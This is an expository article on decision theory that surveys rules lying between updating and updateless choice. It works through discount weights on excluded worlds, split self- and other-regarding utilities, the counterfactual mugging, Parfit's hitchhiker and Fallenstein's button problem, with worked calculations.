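# Intermediate Positions Between Updateless and Updating Decision Procedures

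## Updating, updateless choice and the space between them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. In its standard versions, the agent follows an updating procedure, which means it revises its beliefs in light of the evidence and then acts on those beliefs. Under an updateless procedure, the agent works out which plan was best before the evidence came in, and follows that plan whatever it then observes. The two procedures agree in nearly all everyday situations. They can differ when somebody can predict the agent, because what the agent would do in one state of affairs can then affect what happens in another.

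The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, where much of the later debate has taken place. Within a few years some participants, including Dai, were asking whether an agent has to be fully updateless. An intermediate position is a rule that still gives weight to possibilities the evidence has ruled out, but only in some cases, or less weight than they had at first.

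### The two rules

A possible world, w, is one complete way things might be, leaving aside the agent's own choice. In the simplest examples, a world is just how a coin lands. The prior, P(w), is the probability the agent gives w before the observations in question. An observation, o, is what the agent then learns. An action, a, is something the agent can do on the spot, while a policy, π, assigns an action, π(o), to every observation the agent might make. Utility, U, is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. In the calculations below, one dollar is one unit of utility.

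An updating agent that has observed o chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, a)

where P(w | o) is the probability of w given o. An updateless agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

and, on observing o, does π(o). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents the second rule as a calculation that needs no input at all. The agent computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. If its memory is good, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

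The second formula contains U(w, π) where the first has U(w, a), because what happens in a world may depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises there. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014), a stripped-down version of Dai's theory, makes this dependence explicit with a function that takes a world and a whole policy and returns an outcome.

The first formula can be simplified. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning from evidence, as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with the observed facts. If each world settles whether the agent will observe o, then P(w | o) equals P(w)/P(o) in the worlds where it does and zero in the others, which are excluded. Dividing by P(o) scales every remaining term equally, so it cannot change which action ranks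 highest. An updating agent would therefore choose the same action if it kept its prior weights and dropped the terms for excluded worlds, whereas an updateless agent keeps those terms at full weight.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, since a policy can assign different actions to different observations. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and earns a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy according to the prior is to say 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which is what an updating agent would say. The updateless agent still includes the excluded worlds in its calculation, but they don't affect its choice, because what it says after drawing a red ball changes nothing in the worlds where the first ball was white.

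### The counterfactual mugging

A predictor breaks this separation between worlds. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard example. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

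| Policy | If tails | If heads | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying has an expected value of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, the heads world is excluded and paying loses $100. For a payment c and a prize b, the value of paying is (b − c)/2 before the toss and −c after tails. The updateless agent pays because it uses the first value, and the updating agent refuses because it uses the second.

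Nesov ruled out two obvious alternative reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. The coin is also deterministic, so no copy of the agent collects the money in a parallel branch of reality. Omega need not be a perfect predictor. If it predicts correctly with probability q whichever policy the agent has, a policy of paying beats a policy of refusing by 5,000(2q − 1) − 50 in expectation. At these stakes, that is positive once q exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

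The other standard case is Parfit's hitchhiker, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller without money is stranded in the desert. A driver good at reading people will take the traveller to town only if she expects to receive $1,000 on arrival, and nothing will enforce a promise to pay. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) assigns a value of −$1,000,000 to the risk of dying in the desert. An updating agent that reached town would refuse to pay, because it would already be safe and paying would only cost it $1,000. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. A policy of paying is worth −$1,000, compared with −$1,000,000 for a policy of refusing.

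Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news would be that one had performed them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presents a close relative of Dai's proposal, points out that both do badly in the hitchhiker's case, so the fault does not lie in a particular view of cause and effect. Once the agent is in town, paying brings about a loss, and learning that it has paid is bad news. The hitchhiker's case still differs from the mugging in an important way. The traveller who pays is alive because they are the sort of person who pays, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails gets nothing in return in the world where they pay.

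### Why an updating agent would bind itself

Suppose an updating agent hears of Omega's game before the toss. It has no evidence about the coin, so its probabilities are the prior. Nesov describes a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. After tails, an updating agent that has signed will pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000, and Omega can foresee this. The agent therefore values signing at $4,950 and not signing at nothing, so it should be willing to buy the contract at any price below $4,950.

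A decision procedure is reflectively stable if, by its own standard, the agent has no reason to replace it or bind itself against it. Updating is not stable in the mugging, because an updating agent wants to keep itself from acting as one if the coin lands tails. Updateless choice is stable there, because the contract would only require the agent to do what it was going to do anyway.

For an agent that ranks acts by their effects, the contract is useful only if it takes effect before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if and only if she foresaw that the agent would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A follower of causal decision theory takes both boxes, but it would eagerly bind itself to taking one if it could do so before the prediction.

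In Nesov's story there is no such chance, since the agent learns of the game only after the coin has been tossed. One response, recommended in the essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, is to resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to, even in unforeseen situations. In this framing, updateless choice is that resolution, and is more a matter of loyalty to one's past self than a theory of which acts are rational. The essay offers the framing as a way to make updateless recommendations easier to accept, but concludes that it ultimately fails and that the usual LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

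Instability seems to count heavily against a rule for a machine that can rewrite itself. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) observes that an artificial agent would judge its decision theory by that same theory and change itself if the theory fell short, while people judge themselves by something harder to pin down, which Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy". Defenders of the orthodox theories reply, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), that some situations reward irrational people, and that one is better off being irrational in those situations. On this view, it is sensible to want to sign Nesov's contract, and also sensible to refuse to pay if one has not signed. The orthodox theorist can thus accept the whole calculation and deny only that it shows anything about what to do after tails.

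### Dai's question

Fallenstein noticed that updating can be redescribed as a fact about what the agent values. The prior stays the same, but every outcome in an excluded world is given the same constant utility. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent then chooses as if it had updated. On this description, an updating agent does not care at all what happens in worlds that it knows are not actual. Fallenstein found this hard to believe of anyone, and would still care about the real world even after turning out to be a merely possible person whose answer to a predictor affected it.

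In March 2014 Dai replied by asking why, even if complete indifference is wrong, the answer couldn't be something in between. An agent might care less about excluded worlds without ignoring them. Or its utility function might have two parts, an other-regarding part that stays updateless and a self-regarding part that changes as the agent makes observations.

Dai illustrated the idea with a counterfactual mugging in which the prize is $101 and the payment is still $100. A fully updateless agent pays, because its expected gain is ½ × 101 − ½ × 100, or 50 cents. It gives up $100 that it actually has for a slightly larger sum in a world that it knows did not come about. An agent that cares one percent less about the heads world refuses, because the prize contributes ½ × 0.99 × 101 = $49.995 and the payment costs $50. The same agent would still pay in the original mugging, where the prize is a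 hundred times the payment. The smaller prize also requires a nearly perfect predictor, since even a fully updateless agent should pay only if Omega is right more than 99.5 percent of the time.

Many people who would pay for a chance at $10,000 would probably refuse to pay the same amount for a chance at $101. This is some evidence that their attitude to excluded worlds is neither purely updating nor purely updateless, but it is weak because a lingering doubt about Omega would produce the same pattern.

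One weightier reason for wanting a middle position is that full updatelessness seems to leave no room for ordinary selfishness, in which a person cares more about himself than about an exact copy of himself. Dai still listed this as an open problem in 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, and wrote in a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) that his view had hardly changed since 2011.

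An updateless agent also relies entirely on its prior probabilities, which may have been poor. Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging shows how much can depend on them. Omega reports that a coin with a one in a thousand chance of landing heads has landed heads, and offers a choice between a very good future for humanity and the destruction of the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have brought about the good future only if it had predicted that the agent would choose destruction on heads. By the prior, the policy of choosing destruction leads to the good future with probability 999/1000, so the updateless agent destroys the world even though it knows the coin landed heads. Fallenstein accepts this conclusion, but it is easier to accept when 999/1000 is the known bias of a coin than when it is a guess the agent made before thinking much about the matter.

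Readers of Nesov's post raised a related difficulty with a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. If the prior probability of meeting this predictor is p and that of meeting the mugger is 1 − p, a policy of paying the mugger is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so an updateless agent pays only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent whose prior p is 0.4 refuses even when it can see that it has met the mugger. If that prior was a mistake, the agent cannot correct it later.

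However, by the agent's own earlier estimate, full updating gives up gains of $4,950 in the mugging and a life in the desert, which the agent would have paid to secure. A middle position is an attempt to keep most of these gains with fewer drawbacks, though whether such a rule would be reflectively stable is a separate question.

The proposals fall into six families. The simplest, suggested by Dai, is a discount, under which every world the evidence excludes keeps a fixed share of its prior weight. Dai also suggested splitting the utility function, so that the agent evaluates outcomes for itself using updated probabilities and everything else using the prior. Under partial commitment, the agent binds itself to the earlier plan with respect to some facts and decides afresh about the rest. A stricter version has the agent keep a commitment only when doing so benefits the one who keeps it, which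 is arguably true of the hitchhiker but not of the person who pays Omega. Other proposals let the agent revise its prior, but only when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. In the bargaining proposals, the agent treats its rival hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and uses the weights they would agree on as its prior.

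## Caring less about worlds the evidence has ruled out

Dai's idea of caring less about excluded worlds needs only one new number. The discount weight, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of its prior weight that an excluded world keeps. After observing o, the agent follows the policy π that maximises

Σ_(w compatible with o) P(w) · U(w, π) + λ · Σ_(w excluded) P(w) · U(w, π)

If λ is 0, the second sum disappears and the agent chooses as an updating agent would. If λ is 1, the two sums add up to the policy's expected utility under the prior, and the agent is updateless.

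In the counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, a policy of paying is worth −½c in the actual world and λ · ½b in the excluded one. Refusing is worth nothing in either. The agent therefore pays exactly when λb > c, or λ > c/b. For a payment of $100, the threshold depends on the prize as follows:

| Prize | The agent pays if λ is above |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 |
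| $200 | 0.50 |
| $101 | 0.9901 |

λ works as an exchange rate. When the two worlds were equally likely to begin with, a dollar in the excluded world is worth λ dollars in the actual one. Dai's agent, which cares one percent less about the heads world, has a λ of 0.99 and falls just short of the last threshold. Someone who would pay for a chance at $10,000 but not for a chance at $101 could have any λ between 0.01 and 0.99, so the intuition behind Dai's example hardly narrows the number down. Before the toss, an agent with a λ in that range would also want to bind itself to pay for the $101 prize, because at that point it has not excluded anything.

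An unreliable predictor has the same effect as a discount. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, the condition for paying becomes λ(2q − 1)b > c. A fully updateless agent facing a predictor that is right 99.5 percent of the time therefore behaves like an agent with a λ of 0.99 facing a perfect predictor. To infer λ from a person's choices in such games, we also need to know how much the person trusts Omega.

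### Surprising evidence and bad priors

The coin need not be fair. If the side that brings the prize has prior probability p, the agent pays when λpb > (1 − p)c. When the agent has observed something improbable, the excluded worlds can still determine its choice even if λ is small.

In Fallenstein's mugging, even a small λ can lead the agent to destroy the world. A coin with a one in a thousand chance of landing heads has landed heads, and the agent can now destroy the world. A policy of doing so would have led to a good future on tails. The excluded tails world has a prior weight of 999/1000, so the agent chooses destruction whenever λ × 999/1000 is more than 1/1000, which means a λ above roughly 0.001. An agent with a λ of 0.01 is indifferent between paying and refusing in Nesov's original game, but here it gives the excluded world about ten times the weight of the actual one.

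One can see why by writing the quantity that the agent maximises in a different way:

λ · E[U] + (1 − λ) · P(o) · E[U | o]

E[U] is the policy's expected utility under the prior, and E[U | o] is its expected utility after updating on the observation o. The factor P(o) shrinks the updated part when o was unlikely. A variant of the rule leaves that factor out and averages the two expectations. Under this variant, the agent pays in Nesov's game if λ is above about 0.02, but destroys the world only if λ is above about one half. The variant fits ordinary intuitions about the two cases better, but it no longer lets each excluded world keep a fixed share of its prior weight.

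Neither version corrects a prior that was wrong about the excluded worlds. Take the agent that gave a probability of 0.4 to meeting a predictor who rewards people for refusing the mugger. After meeting the mugger and hearing that the coin landed tails, it values paying at 3,000λ − 30 and refusing at 4,000λ, so it refuses whatever its λ is. The discount reduces the weights of the mugger's heads world and the rival predictor's world by the same factor, so the mistaken ratio between them doesn't change.

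The rule also depends on what counts as a world. *SUDT* includes a version of the mugging, originally from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, in which Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. On heads it asks all of them to name a side, and on tails it asks one of them at random. The future is good if everyone asked names the side that came up. Before the toss, the best shared plan is to say "tails", which succeeds with probability 999/1000. However, someone who is asked and updates on this will put the odds at about a thousand to one in favor of heads, since on tails Omega would probably have asked someone else.

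Here the evidence rules out the many tails worlds in which Omega asked someone else, and leaves the one in which it asked this person. If everyone reasons alike, people say "tails" when λ is above about 0.001, almost the same threshold as in the one-person game. Now suppose the million people are copies of one agent. On heads they all wake in green rooms, and on tails one wakes in a green room and the rest in red rooms. Omega questions only those in green rooms.

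*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes a world described by its objective properties from a "centered" world, which also specifies which observer the agent is. If worlds are objective, both the heads world and the tails world contain somebody in a green room, so the evidence excludes neither and the agent says "tails" whatever its λ. If worlds are centered and each copy is equally likely to be the agent, the evidence excludes the tails worlds in which the agent is in a red room, and the threshold is again 0.001. A discount rule therefore has to specify which kind of world it applies to.

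### The pseudo-Bayesian rule

So far the agent's policy has not affected what the agent observes. The hitchhiker's case is different, because the traveller sees the town only if the driver expects payment. Whether the evidence rules out a world can then depend on the policy being considered.

Fallenstein took up this complication in 2014 with a function, written here as m(w, π), that specifies in which worlds the agent exists as a conscious observer. It equals 1 if the agent consciously makes the observation in question when it follows π in w, and 0 if not. Fallenstein used it to define two ways of updating. Under "naive Bayesian decision theory", the agent works out a separate set of updated probabilities for each policy and maximises

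Σ_w P(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π) / Σ_w P(w) · m(w, π)

Under "pseudo-Bayesian decision theory", the agent maximises only the numerator. It keeps its prior probabilities but assigns zero utility to any outcome in which it is not there to make the observation. This interpretation of updating as indifference prompted Dai's question.

The denominator is the probability that the agent makes the observation. If that probability is the same under every policy, dividing by it does not change the policies' order, so both rules rank them the same way. In the counterfactual mugging, the probability is one half whether the agent pays or refuses, so the agent refuses under both rules, as it would under ordinary updating.

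The discount rule extends naturally to these cases. The agent maximises

Σ_w P(w) · [m(w, π) + λ(1 − m(w, π))] · U(w, π)

which is the pseudo-Bayesian rule when λ is 0 and updateless choice when λ is 1.

### The button problem

Fallenstein's main argument against both forms of updating is a story in which Omega wakes the agent in 2100, after decades in suspension, and gives it a button. Pressing the button causes the agent a small personal loss and does nothing else. Omega explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that the agent would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that the agent would not. In any other case, Omega would have woken the agent without giving it a button.

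Let humanity's survival be worth L, the personal loss 1, and the probability of a wrong prediction ε, which is below one half. Suppose also that survival and extinction were equally likely. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Prior | Policy of pressing | Policy of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, correct prediction | ½(1 − ε) | Button, L − 1 | No button, L |
| Survival, wrong prediction | ½ε | No button, L | Button, L |
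| Extinction, correct prediction | ½(1 − ε) | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Extinction, wrong prediction | ½ε | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

An updateless agent values pressing at ½L − ½ and not pressing at ½L, so it does not press. This is surely right, because the policy has no effect on whether humanity survives. It only determines in which worlds the agent receives a button and whether it then suffers the loss.

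With a discount, the outcomes marked "no button" count at a share λ. Pressing is worth ½[(1 − ε)L + λεL − 1], and not pressing is worth ½[εL + λ(1 − ε)L]. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the agent presses when

(1 − λ)(1 − 2ε)L > 1

When λ is 0, this is the pseudo-Bayesian verdict, and also the naive Bayesian one, since the agent has a one in two chance of receiving the button under either policy. If Omega is wrong one time in a hundred, an agent with a λ of 0.9 presses once L exceeds about 10, and one with a λ of 0.99 presses once L exceeds about 102. Even an agent with a λ of 0.999999 makes the mistake of pressing when L is a little over a million. The survival of humanity is plausibly worth far more than a million small personal losses, and for any fixed λ below 1, a large enough L produces the mistake.

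The discount causes the mistake because pressing changes which outcomes count in full. An agent that presses will probably hold the button in a world where humanity survived, so it gives that survival full weight. An agent that doesn't press will probably hold the button in a world where humanity died out, and it gives survival elsewhere only the weight λ. The agent therefore accepts a loss to be present in the better world, even though that world would have been no worse without it.

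Updating leads to this mistake only under some decision theories. A causal decision theorist who updates would also leave the button alone, because nothing anyone does in 2100 can affect whether humanity has already died out. The argument applies to agents that let their policy affect the probabilities or weights of worlds. Anyone who finds causal decision theory unattractive for other reasons, such as its failure in the hitchhiker's case, can't easily use it to defend the discount.

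Fallenstein considered a repair that excludes a world only if the agent would not make the observation there under any policy. In the button problem, each of the four worlds contains a button under one policy or the other, so none is excluded and the agent does not press, whatever its λ. In the mugging, the heads world is still excluded and the threshold is still c/b.

Fallenstein rejected the repair as ad hoc, partly because the result could depend on which actions are listed. Suppose Omega asks for $100 without revealing how the coin landed. It always asks on tails, and on heads it asks only those who would respond by shouting. An agent that would either pay or refuse can infer from the request that the coin landed tails. If shouting is not on its list of options, the agent refuses. But adding shouting to the list, even though the agent has no intention of shouting, keeps the heads world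 from being excluded, and the agent then pays for the prize there even when λ is 0.

### The zero-point problem

Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome normally leaves all preferences unchanged, so the choice of zero is arbitrary. Under the discount rule, adding a constant can change preferences when the policy affects whether the observation occurs.

If one adds a constant k to every utility, the value of a policy rises by

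k · [λ + (1 − λ) · P(o occurs under π)]

When the observation is equally likely under every policy, all policies gain the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This is true in the button problem, so the choice of zero doesn't cause the mistake there. When the probability differs between policies, a positive k favours policies that make the observation more likely, and a negative k favours policies that make it less likely.

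In the hitchhiker problem, for example, suppose the driver is never wrong, death is 1,000,000 units worse than arriving for free, and paying costs 1,000. The traveller is in town and deciding whether to pay. Under a policy of refusing, the traveller would have died in the desert and never seen the town, so that outcome gets a weight of only λ.

| Policy | Value if death scores 0 | Value if death scores −1,000,000 |
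|---|---|---|
| Pay | 999,000 | −1,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1,000,000λ |

A pseudo-Bayesian traveller, whose λ is 0, pays on the first scoring and refuses on the second, even though both scorings describe the same preferences. A traveller who updates in the ordinary way refuses on either scoring, because that traveller takes arrival as given and compares paying with keeping the money.

A positive λ makes the problem less obvious but does not remove it. On the second scoring, the traveller pays if λ is above 0.001, so an agent with a λ of one half pays on both scorings. But if every utility is lowered by another 2,000,000, paying is worth −2,001,000 and refusing is worth half of −3,000,000, or −1,500,000, so this agent refuses. For every λ below 1, some choice of zero makes the traveller refuse.

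One could fix the problem by choosing a reference level r and replacing the utility u of each unobserved outcome with λu + (1 − λ)r. If r shifts along with the utility scale, decisions no longer depend on where zero is. But someone then has to choose r. Fallenstein objects in the comments on *SUDT* that r has no counterpart in ordinary updating, and that it is odd for r to influence decisions if its only purpose is to reproduce intuitions about evidence. Suppose Omega will create an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. A pseudo-Bayesian agent presses if the resulting world has a utility above zero, so the arbitrary choice of zero determines whether the agent treats existing as better than not existing.

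Fallenstein concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general and that we should use updateless choice instead, even in a counterfactual mugging where the coin decided the colour of the sky long before anyone was born. Updateless choice does no worse in ordinary problems, because the two procedures agree on them.

### Belief or concern

These objections are strongest if λ is a technical device for taking account of evidence, but it may instead describe what the agent cares about. In the formula, λ appears only in the product P(w) · λ · U(w, π), so the agent makes the same choices whether λ scales the probability or the utility.

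Dai had explored this ambiguity in 2009 in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which considers four accounts of the weights that people assign to possible worlds. The weights might be beliefs about which single world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or measures of how real each world is. On the fourth account, which Dai leaned towards, all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much one cares about each. The starting weights look arbitrary on every account, but Dai thought this might matter less if the weights are values, because people are allowed to have values without justifying them.

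A commenter on *SUDT* applied a similar idea to Fallenstein's mugging. The commenter's agent cares a great deal about how things go in its own world and only a little about how they go in others. It is inclined to save its own world, though with some hesitation. In the discount rule, λ is the ratio of the agent's concern for other worlds to its concern for its own. If the coin had a one in a thousand chance of landing heads, the agent saves its world only if λ is below about 0.001, which is very close to complete indifference to other worlds. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem description and that it is not a decision theory's job to correct them.

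The commenter hesitated partly because they suspected that the agent might be inside a simulation run by Omega. Such a suspicion is a belief, but it can produce the same behaviour as a discount. Suppose that, in Nesov's game, an updating agent thinks there is a probability s that Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating someone who is told that the coin landed tails. The agent's experience then occurs in the heads world with probability s. If the agent also cares about money received outside the simulation, it pays when sb > c, with s in the place of λ. But the agent should revise s as it learns more about how Omega makes predictions, whereas a λ that expresses concern doesn't depend on any such fact.

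This freedom is also the main worry about treating weights as concern. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* defends the view but acknowledges that it seems to imply that people with different beliefs are never wrong and merely care about different futures. One reader of Dai's essay asked why he should not then care only about worlds where everything goes as he wishes. Dai answered that people do not have such preferences. Even someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not start spending all their money on lottery tickets.

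David Matolcsi goes further in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), treating the weights as part of one's moral philosophy. He finds weighting worlds by how dramatic they are about as appealing as weighting them by how simple their laws are. Evidence still matters in his view, because it shows which worlds a person in this situation can influence. After allowing for this, he estimates that only about one percent of his decisions' influence on what he values comes through worlds he cares about for reasons other than mathematical simplicity.

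However, neither Dai's account nor Matolcsi's directly supports a discount. Both allow an agent to care more about some worlds than others from the start, but an agent with such fixed weights is updateless with an unusual prior. An agent with a λ below 1 gives heads and tails equal weight before the toss, then cares less about heads because the coin landed tails. Defending this as a matter of values requires accepting that learning a fact can change what an agent wants as well as what it believes.

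An advocate of updating can ask why the excluded world should keep any weight. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent that has not already committed itself has no reason to decide as if from its earlier perspective, because the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". The essay acknowledges that it has no further argument against someone who takes choosing by the prior to be a basic principle. A discount does not fully satisfy either side, because advocates of updating would give the excluded world no weight and their opponents would give it full weight.

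Fallenstein accepted that an agent with pseudo-Bayesian preferences should press the button, but doubted that anyone has them. The same doubt applies to milder discounts. An agent with a λ of 0.99 that values humanity's survival at 1,000 in worlds where it holds the button values it at 990 in worlds where it does not. With a predictor that is wrong one time in a hundred, this difference creates an expected advantage of 9.8, so the agent accepts a loss of 1 to get it. It is understandable to care less about one's own fortunes in a world that did not come about, but much harder to see why everyone else's lives should be worth less because Omega did not hand one a button.

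## Splitting the utility function into self-regarding and other-regarding parts

Dai's second suggestion was to split the utility function, so that only the self-regarding part responds to evidence. Dai gave no formula, but if U_self stands for that part and U_other for the other-regarding part, the natural one has the agent, after observing o, follow the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U_other(w, π) + Σ_(w compatible with o) P(w) · U_self(w, π)

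Suppose that a share α of each dollar the agent receives ends up serving others, and the remaining 1 − α serves the agent. In the counterfactual mugging, after tails, a policy of paying has an other-regarding value of ½αb − ½αc, because this part still includes the heads world. Its self-regarding value is −½(1 − α)c, because this part includes only tails. The total is ½αb − ½c, and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays exactly when

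αb > c

The share α replaces the discount weight λ, and the thresholds stay the same. Someone who gives away a tenth of what they receive would pay $100 for any prize above $1,000, but not for one of $101.

The two rules treat the prize differently when it benefits somebody else. Under the split, the payment counts in full because it is made in the actual world, but the prize counts only by the share of it that benefits others. If Omega would have sent the prize to a hospital, that share is 1, so an agent that values the hospital's dollars as highly as its own pays $100 for a $101 donation. If the prize is a pleasure that only the agent would have enjoyed, the share is 0 and the agent refuses, however great the pleasure. An agent that applies a discount instead would treat the two prizes alike.

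### The exchange rate between the parts

The formula above uses prior weights in both sums. Updated probabilities, P(w | o), may seem more natural in the second sum, since an updating agent uses them to evaluate its prospects. Using them there would divide the self-regarding part by P(o). This division makes no difference to an agent that updates on everything, but here it scales only one of the two parts, so it changes how the agent trades its own interests against other people's.

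In an everyday choice with no predictor, suppose an agent has observed o and can either keep something worth s to itself or give it away, which is worth g to others. If the agent weights both parts of its utility function by the prior probability P(o), keeping it is worth P(o) · s and giving it away is worth P(o) · g, so the agent gives whenever g is greater than s. If the agent then divides the self-regarding part by P(o), keeping it is worth s and giving it away is still worth P(o) · g, so the agent gives only if g is greater than s/P(o).

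| Fair coin tosses the agent has watched | P(o) | Benefit to others needed to outweigh one unit for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Every particular sequence of twenty tosses is equally improbable, so watching the coins makes a generous agent almost completely selfish however they land. Since everyone constantly observes things that were unlikely beforehand, an agent that followed the divided rule would soon have no practical concern for others. The fault is hard to see in the mugging, because there the divided rule only raises the threshold for α from 0.01 to about 0.02.

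Leaving the self-regarding part undivided keeps the exchange rate fixed in everyday choices, but it has a drawback when predictors are involved. The agent's own fortunes get only the small weight P(o), while its effects on others in excluded worlds keep their full weight. In Fallenstein's mugging with the thousand-to-one coin, humanity's future is almost entirely other-regarding, so the agent destroys the world it lives in, as an updateless agent would. It would refuse only if it valued its own survival more than 998 times as much as the rest of humanity's future. The agent also depends on its prior in everything that concerns other people, just as an updateless agent does.

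### The button and the hitchhiker

The split rule does better than the discount in the button problem, where pressing lowers the agent's utility by one unit and has no effect on whether humanity survived. If survival, worth L, is wholly other-regarding, it contributes ½L whether or not the agent presses. The self-regarding part counts only worlds in which the agent holds the button, and contributes −½ if the agent presses and 0 otherwise, so the agent does not press, however large L is.

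This result depends on classing survival as other-regarding. Suppose the agent would also enjoy living in a flourishing civilisation, and that this enjoyment is worth l to it. In Fallenstein's story Omega wakes the agent in every case, so the agent would have the enjoyment with or without a button. But the self-regarding part leaves out worlds with no button. If ε is the probability of a wrong prediction, that part is worth ½(1 − ε)l − ½ for pressing and ½εl for not pressing, and the agent presses when

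(1 − 2ε)l > 1

If Omega is wrong one time in a hundred, any l above about 1.02 is enough for the agent to accept a pointless loss so that its good fortune occurs in a world it counts. The agent now makes this mistake only on its own behalf, not on humanity's.

Parfit's hitchhiker raises a similar difficulty, because a traveller's death is mostly a loss to the traveller. Let arriving for free score zero, and let a share α of all gains and losses, including the loss of the traveller's life, fall on others. The policy of paying is worth −1,000. Under a policy of refusing, the traveller never sees the town, so only the loss to others counts, and the policy is worth −1,000,000α. The traveller therefore pays if α is above 0.001, but refuses and dies in the desert if α is below it. Moving the zero point of the self-regarding part can reverse these verdicts, because that part has the same zero-point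 problem as the discount.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai had come to the subject in 2011 by asking how anyone could build a selfish agent. *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three designs. In the first, utility depends on the agent's own perceptions, as in AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that tries to maximise the reward it perceives. Such an agent refuses to pay the mugger because, once it has perceived tails, none of its future perceptions can include the prize.

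The second design has a fixed utility function over states of the world, with a detailed description of the agent written into it from the start. In every possible world, the agent promotes the interests of whoever fits that description. It can be entirely selfish and still pay the mugger, because the person who would have received the prize on heads also fits the description. Dai considered this design reflectively consistent but inapplicable to humans, who are not born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter replied that a pointer would do instead, much as an address in a computer's memory locates data without describing it. However, the same address locates different data on another machine, so two copies of an agent with such a pointer would each care about a different person.

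In the third design, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. It refuses to pay the mugger because the person who would have benefited saw heads. Dai's later suggestion applies this narrowing only to the self-regarding part of the utility function. The agent then stops caring about what it would have had if the coin had landed heads, but still cares about strangers, whatever they have seen.

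Another comment under the essay shows that the narrowing can cause trouble even without a coin or a predictor. A selfish agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to give the other copy two units, since it regards both copies as its future. But a chooser that is selfish in the way the first design describes takes the one unit for itself. The original agent would therefore want to become a different kind of agent.

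Both copies exist in this case, so all the gains and losses occur in the actual world. The chooser learns from the evidence only which copy it is. If a share α of its concern is impartial between the copies, the first option is worth 1 to it and the second is worth 2α, so it chooses the second when α is above one half. This is the mugging condition, αb > c, with b = 2 and c = 1. Dai left open whether a person with such values should fix them as they are now or return to the values they had before their first observation.

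### Preferences that change with the evidence

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended a position much like this split. He argued that updating and updateless agents differ mainly in what they want, and that for many people, whether to update depends on whether the stakes are personal.

The argument begins with a creature whose goals change completely each midnight. It competently pursues art and beauty on Monday, and joy and happiness on Tuesday. On Monday the creature would gladly prevent the change, because otherwise nobody will continue its work on art. But on Tuesday the creature isn't irrational to pursue joy, and it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects just because the same body held different goals the day before. We can call it one agent or a series of agents, since the difference is only in wording.

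Christiano then describes a human case in which Paul thinks, at 7 a.m., that there is an even chance a bell will ring at 8. If somebody has to stub a toe, he does not mind whether it is the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears silence. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the other Paul. An obvious explanation is that Paul always cared about what would happen to him and has now learned which world is real, so his beliefs have changed but not his preferences.

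To test the explanation, Christiano supposes that Paul is duplicated at 7 a.m. and that the copies travel to two cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring. Each copy at first cares equally about both copies, then favours himself once he knows which city he is in. Both copies are real, so neither can have learned that the other does not exist. Christiano also considers the moment before the duplication, when a single Paul knows that there will be two copies and cares about both, though each copy will care mainly about himself once the bell has rung. This addresses the objection that each copy cared about himself all along and was unsure which one he was.

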